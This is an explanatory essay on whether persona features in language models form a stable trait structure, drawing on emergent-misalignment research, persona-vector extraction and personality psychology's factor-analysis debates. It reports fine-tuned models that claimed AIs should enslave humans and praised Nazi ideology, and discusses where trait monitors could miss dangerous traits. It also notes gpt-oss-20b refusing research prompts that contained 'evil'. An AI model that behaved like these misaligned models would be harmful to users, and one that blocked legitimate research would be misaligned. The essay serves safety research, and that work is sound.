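# Do persona features in language models have a stable trait structure?

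## Persona features, misalignment and the question of structure

A persona feature is a variable inside a language model that corresponds to a character, such as a pirate or a helpful assistant, or to a character trait, such as cruelty or flattery. Researchers find these features by recording the numbers a model computes while it writes, and they can often change the model's behaviour by changing those numbers. Some persona features have higher values when a model becomes misaligned, meaning it starts to act against its developers' intentions or its users' interests.

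Many personality psychologists hold that human traits reduce to a few dimensions, and that the same dimensions appear in different groups of people. Whether persona features have a similar structure is an open question. It matters in practice because a developer monitoring a model for signs of problems has to decide how many things to monitor.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model starts with a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. Some additions bring in information from earlier tokens, and others use only what is already in the list. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe the list as a single vector that the model updates step by step in one space. Researchers call this the residual stream. The list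 at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular weighted combination of the numbers. There is good evidence that models represent many concepts as directions, including sentiment, truth and the refusal of a request. The further an activation h lies along a concept's direction v, the more strongly the concept is present, and the projection h·v / ‖v‖ measures this distance. To compare two directions, researchers take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model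 is writing and see how the text changes.

A persona direction is a direction that separates text expressing a character or trait from text that does not.

The same model usually exists in several versions. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a base model that will continue any document but has no settled role. Post-training on conversations between a user and an assistant then produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind the public talks to. A fine-tune is a copy that someone has trained further on a particular dataset. These versions normally have the same layers and number of activations per layer, so a researcher can take a direction from one version and look for it in another.

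### How researchers extract a persona direction

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual method for finding persona directions, which it calls "persona vectors". Later studies have followed this method with small changes. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) describe every step of their version. They looked for directions for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model.

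First, another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of contrasting system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. For empathy, one prompt in a pair asked for deep understanding and compassion, and the other asked for detachment and told the model to dismiss the person's emotional state. Haiku also wrote 40 situations likely to bring out the trait, such as a close friend who has just lost a job. Combining each of the ten prompts with each situation gave 400 responses.

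A model does not always follow its prompt, so Karny and colleagues then filtered the responses. They had GPT-4.1-mini score each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. They kept responses to positive prompts if the responses scored above 50, and responses to negative prompts if they scored below 50.

What remained was arithmetic. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each response, averaged again over all the responses on each side, and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the same operation as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

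v(t, ℓ) = mean of h(x, ℓ) over D⁺ − mean of h(x, ℓ) over D⁻

Here t is the trait, ℓ the layer, h(x, ℓ) the average activation over the tokens of response x at that layer, and D⁺ and D⁻ the sets of responses with and without the trait. The method gives one direction per layer. Both sets of responses come from the same model and deal with the same situations, so subtracting removes most of what they have in common (topic, language, grammar).

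The variations are mostly in how responses are filtered and how activations are averaged. *Persona Matters* (2026) requires a response to score at least 50 for coherence as well as for the trait, which removes gibberish. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) feeds the whole conversation back through the model but averages over only the response tokens, so the instruction's words don't enter the average directly. Characters need a different method because a character such as a pirate has no obvious opposite. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models play 275 roles, computed an average activation for each, and subtracted the average over all the roles.

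Two weaknesses of the method limit what it can show about trait structure. First, the subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, whether or not it belongs to the trait. If a model plays both cruelty and arrogance in a theatrical voice, the two directions will share a theatrical component, and the traits will look more closely related than they are. Second, the method can fail to produce a direction at all. Zeng and colleagues tried to extract 53 traits from two open models, and one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any responses when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, which left D⁺ empty. They got a usable direction only by extracting it from a fine-tune of the model and transferring it to the original. In a well-guarded model, the method may therefore miss the traits that matter most for safety.

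### Emergent misalignment

Persona directions drew attention because they help to explain emergent misalignment as well as what a model does when a prompt tells it to play a part. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that nobody asked for and that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment, which they first released in February 2025, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

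Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Every answer in the dataset was code with a security vulnerability, without any comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests of the same kind. Its behavior also changed in conversations unrelated to code, where it asserted that AIs should enslave humans, gave harmful or illegal advice, and praised Nazi ideology.

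To measure this, Betley and colleagues asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer for harm, and a similar judge removed incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original model 0%. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

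In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce comparable misalignment, and neither did "jailbreak" fine-tuning, which trains a model to comply with harmful requests. The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user asked for vulnerable code, for instance for educational purposes. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues infer that the content of the answers alone does not explain the effect, and that the apparent intent of the assistant matters.

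The effect does not depend on code either. In another experiment, they had a model continue number sequences under an instruction to be evil, deleted the instruction, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers, which often included 666 and 911. Misalignment appeared again, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and also with reinforcement learning, in which the model sees no example answers and receives only a score. Some of their reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, wrote there that they were taking on a "bad boy" persona. Inside GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled the effect was one that Wang and colleagues call a toxic persona.

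So fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changed many others. The overall rates of harm don't show how many separate tendencies changed, because a single score combines cruelty, deceit and contempt for humanity. Two fine-tuned models with the same rate could be misaligned in different ways.

### The persona selection hypothesis

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation that shows why the question of structure matters. They credit the idea to earlier writers. To predict the next word of a novel or a forum thread, a base model has to anticipate what particular people would say, so it learns to simulate many characters in pretraining. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares this to developers choosing one character to place centre stage from a cast of heroes, villains,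 philosophers and programmers.

On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, based on what sort of character would give that answer to that request. A malicious programmer is more likely than a competent, honest one to slip a vulnerability into a customer's code, so training on such code strengthens the malicious candidate characters, along with their other traits. If the user has asked for vulnerable code, a helpful programmer would supply it too, so the example is not evidence of malice, which matches the result of the educational control.

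In its strictest form the hypothesis treats fine-tuning as something close to Bayesian updating:

P(character | data) ∝ P(character) × P(data | character)

An invented example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose a model gives 95% of its weight to a careful professional and 5% to a saboteur, and the saboteur is 100 times more likely to give a certain insecure answer. After training on one such answer, the saboteur's share is 5 / (5 + 0.95), or about 84%. Marks and colleagues think the strict form is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it makes the prediction about traits exact. Let L be the likelihood of the training data under each character, and B the strength of some trait in each character. The average level of B then changes by Cov(B, L) / mean(L), with both calculated using the model's weights on the characters before training. A trait that was not trained directly will therefore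 change if, among the characters the model has learned, it tends to occur with whatever the training rewarded.

Traits that often appear together in human writing should therefore change together in a model, and two models with similar pretraining text should show similar groups of traits. The hypothesis does not determine how many groups there are, because characters in books and on the internet might differ mainly in how good or bad they are, or in hundreds of ways.

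Some evidence supports the claim that the characters come from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, the main dimensions of variation among roles were nearly identical to those of the instruction-tuned version. This was a weak test, because the base model processed text that the instruction-tuned version had written. Marks and colleagues also warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that arise later, which would lead researchers to find a disproportionate number of them.

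*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve characters. It argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment that post-training put in place. Traits would still move together, because all of them would revert towards the base model. Two results suggest that erosion isn't the full explanation. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which had no such alignment to lose, and it also became misaligned when trained on insecure code but not on secure code. (The model answered every question in code, so they had to embed the questions in a programming task, and they advise caution about the exact rates.) Wang and colleagues saw strong misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

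Erosion does seem to be part of what happens. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised 24 traits one at a time in three models and measured the spillover, the change in the untargeted traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average spillover pointed back towards the base model, with a correlation of 0.88 across the traits. They call the persona selection account "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive, partly because the pattern of spillover depended on whether they raised a trait by prompting, example answers or reinforcement learning. The method should matter much less if selecting a character were all that happened.

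### Three possible answers

Marks and colleagues recommend monitoring a model with detectors for a list of traits that researchers have chosen, such as deception, and Anthropic does this in its pre-release audits. How much a short list can catch depends on how the traits are related to one another.

One possibility is that misalignment has a single general dimension. Every harmful fine-tune would push activations along the same line, some further than others, and cruelty, deceit and hostility to humans would rise together. A monitor would need to track only one direction. It would not show what kind of harm to expect, but it would detect harm from training data that nobody had thought to test.

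Misalignment might instead involve a few trait dimensions, say one for hostility and another for dishonesty. A small panel of detectors would then be enough, and a developer could estimate a trait without its own detector from the dimensions it depends on. But if fine-tuning shifts the dimensions, a panel calibrated on the original model will give false readings on the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuned models need monitoring most. The Assistant Axis, the direction from the average role to a model's default character, is a candidate for one such dimension.

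Persona features may instead be numerous and only loosely related. Detectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination would then measure little beyond those three traits. A model could become more inclined to seek power while all three readings stayed the same. Developers would have to search for far more features and rely mainly on behavioural tests after each new round of training.

The structure of persona features affects how to interpret a partial signal. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the average activation by a vector d, and a monitor measures activations along k orthogonal directions. The share of d's squared length that the monitor captures is the sum of the squared cosines between d and each direction. With one direction and a cosine of 0.6, the share is 36%. If misalignment has a single dimension and the monitor has found it, the other 64% is harmless, perhaps code formatting or medical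 vocabulary. If there are many loosely related features, the other 64% may contain another dangerous trait.

Mixed answers are also possible, since harmful behaviours might share one direction while humour, curiosity and politeness vary separately. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the persona directions known from earlier work shift together during fine-tuning and are not at right angles, but that this doesn't settle whether they form a structured space. Some correlation between traits is compatible with all three answers. To distinguish between these answers, researchers need to measure many traits in many models or fine-tunes, and have a rule for deciding when two sets of measurements show the same dimension.

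## How psychologists derived human traits, and why they disagree on the number

Personality psychologists have disagreed since the 1930s about whether human traits reduce to two or three dimensions, to five or six, or to many more. Most of the evidence on all sides comes from trait words. The lexical hypothesis holds that languages develop words for the differences between people that matter in daily life, and more words for differences that matter more. If so, words such as "talkative", "rude" and "generous" are a sample of the traits themselves. A dictionary also has an advantage over a questionnaire, because no psychologist compiled it with a theory of personality in mind.

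### From a dictionary to the Big Five

*Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) divides a lexical study into three steps. Researchers choose a manageable set of words, have a large sample of people rate themselves or others on each word, and reduce the ratings to a few dimensions. For the last step they usually use factor analysis, a method for finding unobserved variables that would explain why some ratings rise and fall together. If people rated as talkative also tend to be rated as bold and energetic, one factor may account for all three ratings.

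In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed 17,953 terms for describing people from an unabridged Webster's dictionary. That was too many for any sample of raters to work through, so Raymond Cattell condensed the roughly 4,500 terms that describe traits into 35 scales, each with a cluster of adjectives and phrases at either end. He reported at least a dozen factors, but other researchers who analysed his variables could replicate only five, according to *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (Goldberg, 1993). Donald Fiske used 22 of the variables in 1949 and found five factors that appeared in self-ratings, peer ratings and observers' ratings. By 1961, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, working for the US Air Force, had also found five across several samples.

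Warren Norman, who confirmed the five factors in 1963, thought that Cattell's 35 scales represented English poorly and that a better sample of words would reveal more factors. He collected information on about 2,800 trait terms but never tested this. Goldberg did, using as many as 587 adjectives, and still found five factors, a result he published in 1990. John Digman had believed in at least ten factors but changed his mind while preparing some classic data sets for a course in 1978. He found that the factors from different studies corresponded when he extracted five from each data set, but not when he extracted six or more.

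The Big Five are extraversion (talkative, assertive), agreeableness (kind, trusting), conscientiousness (organised, reliable), neuroticism (nervous, moody) and openness (imaginative, curious). Each covers hundreds of narrower traits, and Goldberg says no one meant to reduce personality to five traits.

Paul Costa and Robert McCrae did the most to spread the model, through a questionnaire called the NEO Personality Inventory. They started with three dimensions and added agreeableness and conscientiousness after they saw the results of the lexical studies. The agreement between their questionnaire and those studies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

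### The case for a sixth factor

The research behind the Big Five dealt almost entirely with American English. From about 1990, psychologists ran lexical studies in other languages, using larger sets of words than early computers could handle. In 2004, Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues compared studies in seven languages (Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish) and reported that a similar set of six factors recurred. Ashton and Lee proposed these six as an alternative to the Big Five in *Empirical, Theoretical, and Practical Advantages of the HEXACO Model of Personality Structure* (2007). HEXACO stands for Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, eXtraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness to Experience.

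Extraversion, conscientiousness and openness are nearly the same in both models. Agreeableness and neuroticism change. Ashton, Lee and Goldberg (2007) explain that in several languages the words for patience and irritability went mainly with agreeableness, whereas the Big Five places bad temper under neuroticism. Words for sensitivity and toughness went with the emotional factor. As a simplification, suppose that Big Five agreeableness (A) and neuroticism (N) are axes at right angles. The HEXACO versions are then roughly the same axes turned by 45 degrees:

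HEXACO Agreeableness ≈ (A − N) / √2

Emotionality ≈ (A + N) / √2

A patient, forgiving person scores high on the first axis, and a sentimental, anxious person scores high on the second. Both pairs of axes describe the same plane, so anyone's position on one pair can be converted into a position on the other. Goldberg compares choosing between them to mapmaking, where many sets of coordinates would map the earth equally well and the profession had to agree on one. Two personality models can therefore define traits differently without disagreeing about how people vary.

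The dispute over Honesty-Humility is different because HEXACO's proponents hold that it adds a dimension the Big Five lacks. Honesty-Humility has four facets, or narrower components, which are sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. Proponents say that people high in it don't exploit others even when they could get away with it, whereas people high in HEXACO Agreeableness keep cooperating with someone who is exploiting them a little.

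Economic games support this distinction. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Honesty-Humility predicts how much the first player gives. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. HEXACO Agreeableness predicts who will accept an unfair offer. Big Five agreeableness predicts each result less well. The extra factor also improves prediction outside the laboratory. In a 2019 meta-analysis of theft, absenteeism and other harmful conduct at work, Pletzer and colleagues found that the six HEXACO scales explained 32% of the variance in self-reports, while the Big Five explained 23%.

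Defenders of the Big Five reply that honesty belongs to agreeableness, if agreeableness is defined broadly enough. Denissen, Soto and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Incorporating prosocial vs. antisocial trait content in Big Five measurement*, hoping to add a separate honesty scale to the BFI-2, a common Big Five questionnaire. For the first of three studies, they wrote 24 items about sincerity, modesty and greed, gave them to 800 people, and kept 12, partly for their low overlap with the existing scales. The new scale agreed well with established measures of Honesty-Humility. Even so, it was too close to agreeableness to count as a separate domain, and they concluded that it worked best as a facet.

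This result is serious because they had selected items to avoid it. But they had also decided in advance to keep the existing Big Five scales unchanged, so the study could not show whether a rotated set of six factors would have described the same people better. HEXACO's proponents add that questionnaires written to measure five factors will tend to yield five, and that only word studies sample traits without relying on a theory. Ashton and Lee themselves acknowledged in 2001 that someone who insists on uncorrelated factors could treat honesty as a large, peripheral part of a very broad agreeableness factor.

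### Deceit, greed and the dark factor

The two models differ most in where they place harmful traits. Flattery, fraud, greed and a sense of entitlement all lie at the low pole of Honesty-Humility, but are spread over several factors in the Big Five. Psychologists often study such traits as the Dark Triad of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cynical, manipulative approach to other people). Denissen and colleagues describe narcissism as a mixture of low agreeableness and high extraversion, while the socially deviant side of psychopathy combines low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism.

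Paulhus and Klaiber (2020) call the attempt to map dark traits onto five factors messy. Lee and Ashton (2005) found that the dark traits' correlations with the Big Five do not account for their correlations with one another. Something else must make narcissists more likely to be manipulative, and low Honesty-Humility is a good candidate.

Deception and manipulation are also among the behaviours that developers most want to detect in a language model. One direction might be enough to detect both if models organised traits as HEXACO does. With a Big Five structure, a researcher would have to combine several directions, because a monitor for disagreeableness alone would miss a model that lies but is charming and well organised.

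*The dark core of personality* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2018) proposed a still more general explanation, the dark factor, or D. D is a tendency to maximise one's own utility while disregarding, accepting or maliciously causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. The researchers treat narcissism, sadism, spitefulness and similar traits as expressions of D. In the University of Copenhagen's announcement, *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, Zettler compares D with the general factor of intelligence, which Charles Spearman proposed because people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others.

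Critics have asked whether D is just a new name for low Honesty-Humility. Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and low Honesty-Humility*, using four studies with more than 2,500 people in total. The two constructs shared about 66% of their variance (a correlation of about 0.81). They differed in how well they accounted for various dark traits over time, and in their associations with pretentiousness and distrust. The researchers included Moshagen and Zettler, who had proposed D, but an overlap of two thirds does leave room for a real difference.

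Low Honesty-Humility is mainly about exploiting others for gain, while D, the proposed "dark core" of personality, also includes hurting people for its own sake and believing that they deserve it. The misaligned models that Betley and colleagues studied gave harmful advice from which they had nothing to gain, which resembles D more than greed. The debate has since shifted to agreeableness. Horsten and colleagues describe a proposal that D is the low pole of a very broad blend of Big Five agreeableness with HEXACO's Honesty-Humility, Agreeableness and Altruism. If so, D would be a broader version of a familiar dimension.

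### Fewer dimensions, or many more

The main argument for HEXACO is that its factors recur across languages, but the most demanding test of that argument went against it. In *Only three factors of personality description are fully replicable across languages* (2010), De Raad, Barelds and colleagues took 14 trait taxonomies from 12 languages and extracted solutions with one to six factors from each. They then compared every pair of taxonomies using the words the two had in common. Before each comparison, they rotated one structure to match the other as closely as possible, so that differences in the placing of the axes would not count as failures. They concluded that solutions with three factors replicate on average and solutions with more do not. In a 2014 analysis of 11 taxonomies, De Raad's group called the three factors Affiliation, Dynamism and Order, which are roughly agreeableness,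 extraversion and conscientiousness.

*Cross-Culturally Recurrent Personality Factors* (De Raad and Peabody, 2005) suggests why five factors can seem to appear when only three are robust. In six European studies, conscientiousness was clear, but emotional stability and intellect often failed to emerge in a coherent form, and extraversion and agreeableness often split in two. A researcher who extracts five factors always gets five, so if two of the expected ones are missing, the larger ones may split to make up the number.

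This evidence calls for caution because of how factors are compared across languages. Discussing an earlier comparison of 13 six-factor structures, Saucier (2009) notes that usually only about 30% of the words in one study had a counterpart in another. The matched factors had an average congruence of 0.75, where 1 would mean they were identical. Poor translation and the small overlap in words would lower that figure even if speakers of both languages had the same traits in mind.

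The two sides also apply different standards. In 2008, Lee and Ashton gave students descriptions of the six HEXACO factors and lists of the adjectives that defined each factor in a particular language. The students rated how similar each description was to each list without knowing which belonged together, and their ratings largely agreed with the researchers' matches. So people can recognise six common themes in factor structures that agree only moderately when compared numerically. HEXACO's proponents suspect that the full set of six appears mainly in languages with many speakers and a long written tradition, and they do not claim that it is universal. Bizumic and Monaghan (2020), in *The HEXACO Model*, accept most of the arguments for the model but also question its universality.

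Some psychologists propose fewer than three factors. In a review of lexical studies in 16 languages, Saucier finds that structures with one or two factors replicate most easily, although structures with more factors probably predict more. Another argument for two factors is that scores on the Big Five correlate. Digman proposed in 1997 that agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability share one higher-order factor, and that extraversion and openness share another. Later writers called the first factor stability and the second plasticity.

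These higher-order factors may arise partly because people describe themselves flatteringly. Lee and Ashton estimated in 2013 that four of the five scales in one Big Five questionnaire loaded about 0.40 on a response bias factor, with neuroticism loading negatively. Bias alone would produce a correlation of 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 between two scales that each load 0.40. Ashton and colleagues could also explain the correlations without any higher-order factor, by allowing some narrow traits to belong to two of the Big Five.

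Research on first impressions separately arrived at two dimensions. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) traces this research to a 1968 study by Rosenberg and colleagues of which traits people think go together. They used multidimensional scaling, which places items judged similar close together on a map. One axis of the map ran from socially good to socially bad, and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad. Social psychologists now call these dimensions warmth and competence. They describe how observers organise their impressions of other people, so two dimensions could be correct for impressions even if the people observed vary in six ways.

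Both of those axes are evaluative, and evaluation may explain much of the success of small trait models. People who like a colleague tend to rate that colleague favourably on everything. In the 1960s Dean Peabody designed sets of words that separate evaluation from description. "Generous" and "extravagant" both describe a person who spends freely, but only "generous" is a compliment; "thrifty" and "stingy" are the equivalent pair for a person who spends little. He found one dimension of general evaluation and two of description, assertiveness and impulse control. Goldberg observes that all of the Big Five except extraversion are strongly evaluative. A single dimension of misalignment could likewise be a general contrast between good and bad characters.

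At the other extreme, *Two, Five, Six, Eight (Thousand)* (2020) argues that psychologists should stop debating which small model is best and accept that human differences have very many dimensions. Some figures from Lee and Ashton's English data support this view. Six factors typically explain only about 25% of the variance in ratings of single adjectives, and explaining 50% would take about 40. Much of the unexplained variance is error, since even close synonyms correlate at only about 0.75. Still, a few broad factors can replicate and yet leave out most of what distinguishes one person from another.

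### Do the words decide the answer?

Jack Block argued in 1995 that the Big Five reflect the choices of the people who selected the trait words. A factor can appear only if the list contains several words related to it, and it becomes more prominent when researchers include more of those words. Cutler and Condon write that one or two people typically cut the list by removing terms they consider redundant, ambiguous or irrelevant.

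The fifth factor shows how leaving out scales can change the factors researchers find. Cattell had written scales about intellect but left them out of his key 1947 studies in favour of an intelligence test, and later dropped the test too. Tupes and Christal worked with the scales that remained and named their fifth factor Culture. When later researchers put the intellect words back, the factor became Intellect.

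Goldberg concedes much of this, writing that the choice of variables has an enormous effect on where the factors lie and that no increase in sample size can correct for it. He replies that much larger sets of English words still gave five factors. That reply is less convincing now than it was in 1993. HEXACO came from larger word sets in more languages, and its proponents say that the early researchers would have found six factors with such data.

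Critics have also called Honesty-Humility a "bloated specific", a narrow trait that looks broad because the list contains many near-synonyms for it. Near-synonyms should correlate very highly and so load very strongly on their factor, but the leading Honesty-Humility words load no more strongly than the leading words of other factors. Researchers who extract persona directions need a similar check, because a list of 20 traits that includes cruelty, malice, spite and sadism is almost guaranteed to produce a large "evil" component.

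Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade raised a more radical objection in 1980, the systematic distortion hypothesis. It holds that when people rate someone from memory, they fill gaps in what they remember with traits that seem to go together. A rater who remembers that Anna is friendly will also call her kind, because the words are close in meaning, whether or not Anna has done anything kind. The correlations between ratings would then reflect the raters' vocabulary. Shweder and D'Andrade compared ratings made from memory with judgements of similarity in meaning and with records that observers made while the behaviour was happening. The pattern of correlations in the ratings was much closer to the pattern of similarities in meaning than to the pattern in the records.

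Peabody and Goldberg later compared ratings of people with judgements of word meaning across seven data sets. The structures were similar, but the ratings had five dimensions and the meanings had six. Shweder and D'Andrade would expect the similarity, but so would supporters of the lexical hypothesis, who think that word meanings grew out of observing people. Cutler and Condon share the latter view and regard the match between meaning and personality as the essence of the hypothesis.

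Defenders of ratings usually point out that they predict things vocabulary cannot explain. A conscientiousness factor from an early study correlated at 0.43 with college grades. Self-ratings of Honesty-Humility predict cheating in experiments and correlate at about 0.50 with ratings by people who know the person very well. These findings show that ratings of a single trait contain information about the person, but they are weaker evidence that traits go together as the ratings imply. If Anna is friendly, for example, two acquaintances can both notice it and both wrongly infer that she is kind.

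Records of behaviour would settle the matter, but researchers have not agreed on how to draw a representative sample of human behaviour. They can record a language model's behaviour far more easily, in thousands of conversations. However, they usually have another model score the responses, and if that model has learned from text that cruel people lie, it may give a cruel but truthful answer a high score for dishonesty.

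## How a claim of stable trait structure is tested

Psychologists disagree about how many traits humans have, but they test their claims in much the same way. They reduce a table of scores to a few underlying dimensions, decide how many to keep, and check whether the same dimensions appear in another group of people. Language model researchers have borrowed this procedure and apply it to behavioural scores and activations. A poor choice at any step can make an unstable structure look stable or hide a real one.

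### Factors and principal components

In factor analysis, a researcher assumes that a few unobserved variables produce the scores. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, write the model for a single factor. With k factors it becomes:

xᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢ₁η₁ + … + λᵢₖηₖ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's score on trait i, and η₁ to ηₖ are the person's levels on the factors. The loading λᵢⱼ is how much the score rises when factor j rises by one unit. The intercept νᵢ is the expected score of someone at zero on every factor, and the error εᵢ covers everything else that affects the score.

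Suppose cruelty, deceit and boastfulness depend on one factor, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and every variable has a variance of 1. Cruelty and deceit should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, cruelty and boastfulness at 0.48, and deceit and boastfulness at 0.42. A researcher sees only the correlations and infers the loadings from them. The square of a loading is the share of a trait's variance that the factor explains, which here is 64%, 49% and 36%, or about 50% on average.

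Principal component analysis has no error term. The first component is the weighted sum of the observed scores that varies most, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. In the same example, the first component has loadings of about 0.85, 0.82 and 0.77 and accounts for 66% of the variance. These figures are higher because the component includes some of each trait's error as well as the variance the traits share. Percentages of variance from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

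Factor analysis and principal component analysis also support different interpretations. As Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) note in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, factor analysts treat their factors as real but unobserved variables. A principal component only summarizes the data. Researchers usually apply principal component analysis to activations, where the largest component may reflect response length or a theatrical style instead of a trait.

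The standard factor model assumes that errors on different traits are unrelated. If a judge model tends to score cruel answers as dishonest too, its errors on the two traits are related, and factor analysis will produce a factor that reflects this scoring bias.

Hunter and colleagues took precautions against this. Their judge, GPT-5.6-luna, first decided whether a response contained any evidence about the trait being scored. They also scored every reference answer on all the other traits and replaced questions that affected more than one unintended trait. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, rescored 1,200 responses and agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.92. However, two models trained on similar text may have the same habit, which comparing their scores would not detect.

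### How many dimensions to keep

An analysis of 19 traits produces up to 19 components, most of them noise. Each component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for, where every trait contributes 1 to the total. In the example with three traits, the first eigenvalue is 1.98 out of a total of 3. The Kaiser criterion, an old rule, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains that this rule regularly keeps too many components, because sampling error alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1.

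Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold with a simulation. The researcher generates perhaps 100 sets of random numbers, each with as many traits and cases as the real data, and calculates their eigenvalues. The researcher then compares the largest real eigenvalue with the largest from each random set, the second largest with the second largest, and so on, keeping factors as long as the real eigenvalue exceeds the average of the random ones or, more strictly, their 95th percentile. According to *Risky Business*, studies comparing rules for retaining factors consistently find that parallel analysis outperforms both the Kaiser criterion and the scree test, in which a researcher looks for a bend in a plot of the eigenvalues.

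The result depends heavily on the number of cases. For purely random data with p traits and n cases, the largest eigenvalue is roughly (1 + √(p/n))². With 19 traits, that is about 2.2 for 80 cases and about 4.4 for 16 cases. With only 16 cases, then, a factor has to account for as much variance as four or five traits to be distinguishable from chance.

Hunter and colleagues prompted or trained versions of three models to show more or less of a trait, and treated each version as a case. With 73 to 89 versions per model, parallel analysis supported three factors in two of the models and four in the third. When they used only the versions fine-tuned to raise a trait, 14 to 18 per model, it supported one or two. A small study may therefore find a single dimension of misalignment only because it has too few cases to detect more.

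Parallel analysis compares factors with those found in random data, where no trait is related to any other, so it is an easy test to pass. It can rule out chance as an explanation for a factor, but it can't rule out that the factor appears only because the trait list contains many near-synonyms.

### Where the axes lie

The researcher still has to choose the axes. Leitgöb and colleagues point out that a factor solution can be rotated in infinitely many ways without changing how well it fits the data. Suppose deceit has loadings of 0.6 and 0.6 on two factors, and flattery 0.6 and −0.6. After a rotation of 45 degrees, deceit loads 0.85 on one factor and zero on the other, and the reverse holds for flattery. Both solutions explain 72% of each trait's variance and imply zero correlation between the traits.

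Varimax, a common rotation method, chooses the axes that make the squared loadings vary as much as possible, so that most are either large or close to zero. Ideally, every trait loads on just one factor, a pattern psychologists call simple structure, which makes the factors easier to name. But varimax also keeps the axes at right angles, which would misrepresent a model in which cruelty and dishonesty are separate but correlated factors.

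The choice of axes affects any comparison between studies. In the example, the first factor has the loadings (0.6, 0.6) before rotation and (0.85, 0) afterwards, and the cosine between those columns is only 0.71. Procrustes rotation, which De Raad and colleagues used to match factors across languages, removes such differences. But because it maximises the measured similarity, it also makes unrelated structures look more alike.

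### The congruence coefficient

Once the axes are in place, researchers compare factors through their loadings. Imagine that three models each yield a factor, with these loadings:

| Trait | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Deceit | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Boastfulness | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Patience | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The usual measure of similarity is Tucker's congruence coefficient, or phi, which is the cosine between two columns of loadings:

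φ(x, y) = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²)

For models A and B, the sum of the products is 1.14 and the sums of squares are 1.18 and 1.17, so φ is about 0.97. Both factors combine cruelty with deceit. For models A and C, φ is 0.82 / 1.18, or about 0.69. The factor in model C combines cruelty with boastfulness. Most of the similarity between A and C comes from cruelty, which has a high loading in both models.

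The conventional cut-offs come from a 2006 study in which Urbano Lorenzo-Seva and Jos ten Berge asked people experienced in factor analysis to judge how similar pairs of factors were. Values from 0.85 to 0.94 corresponded to fair similarity, and factors with values above 0.95 could be considered equal. Hunter and colleagues use a looser standard, treating 0.85 as enough to call two factors the same.

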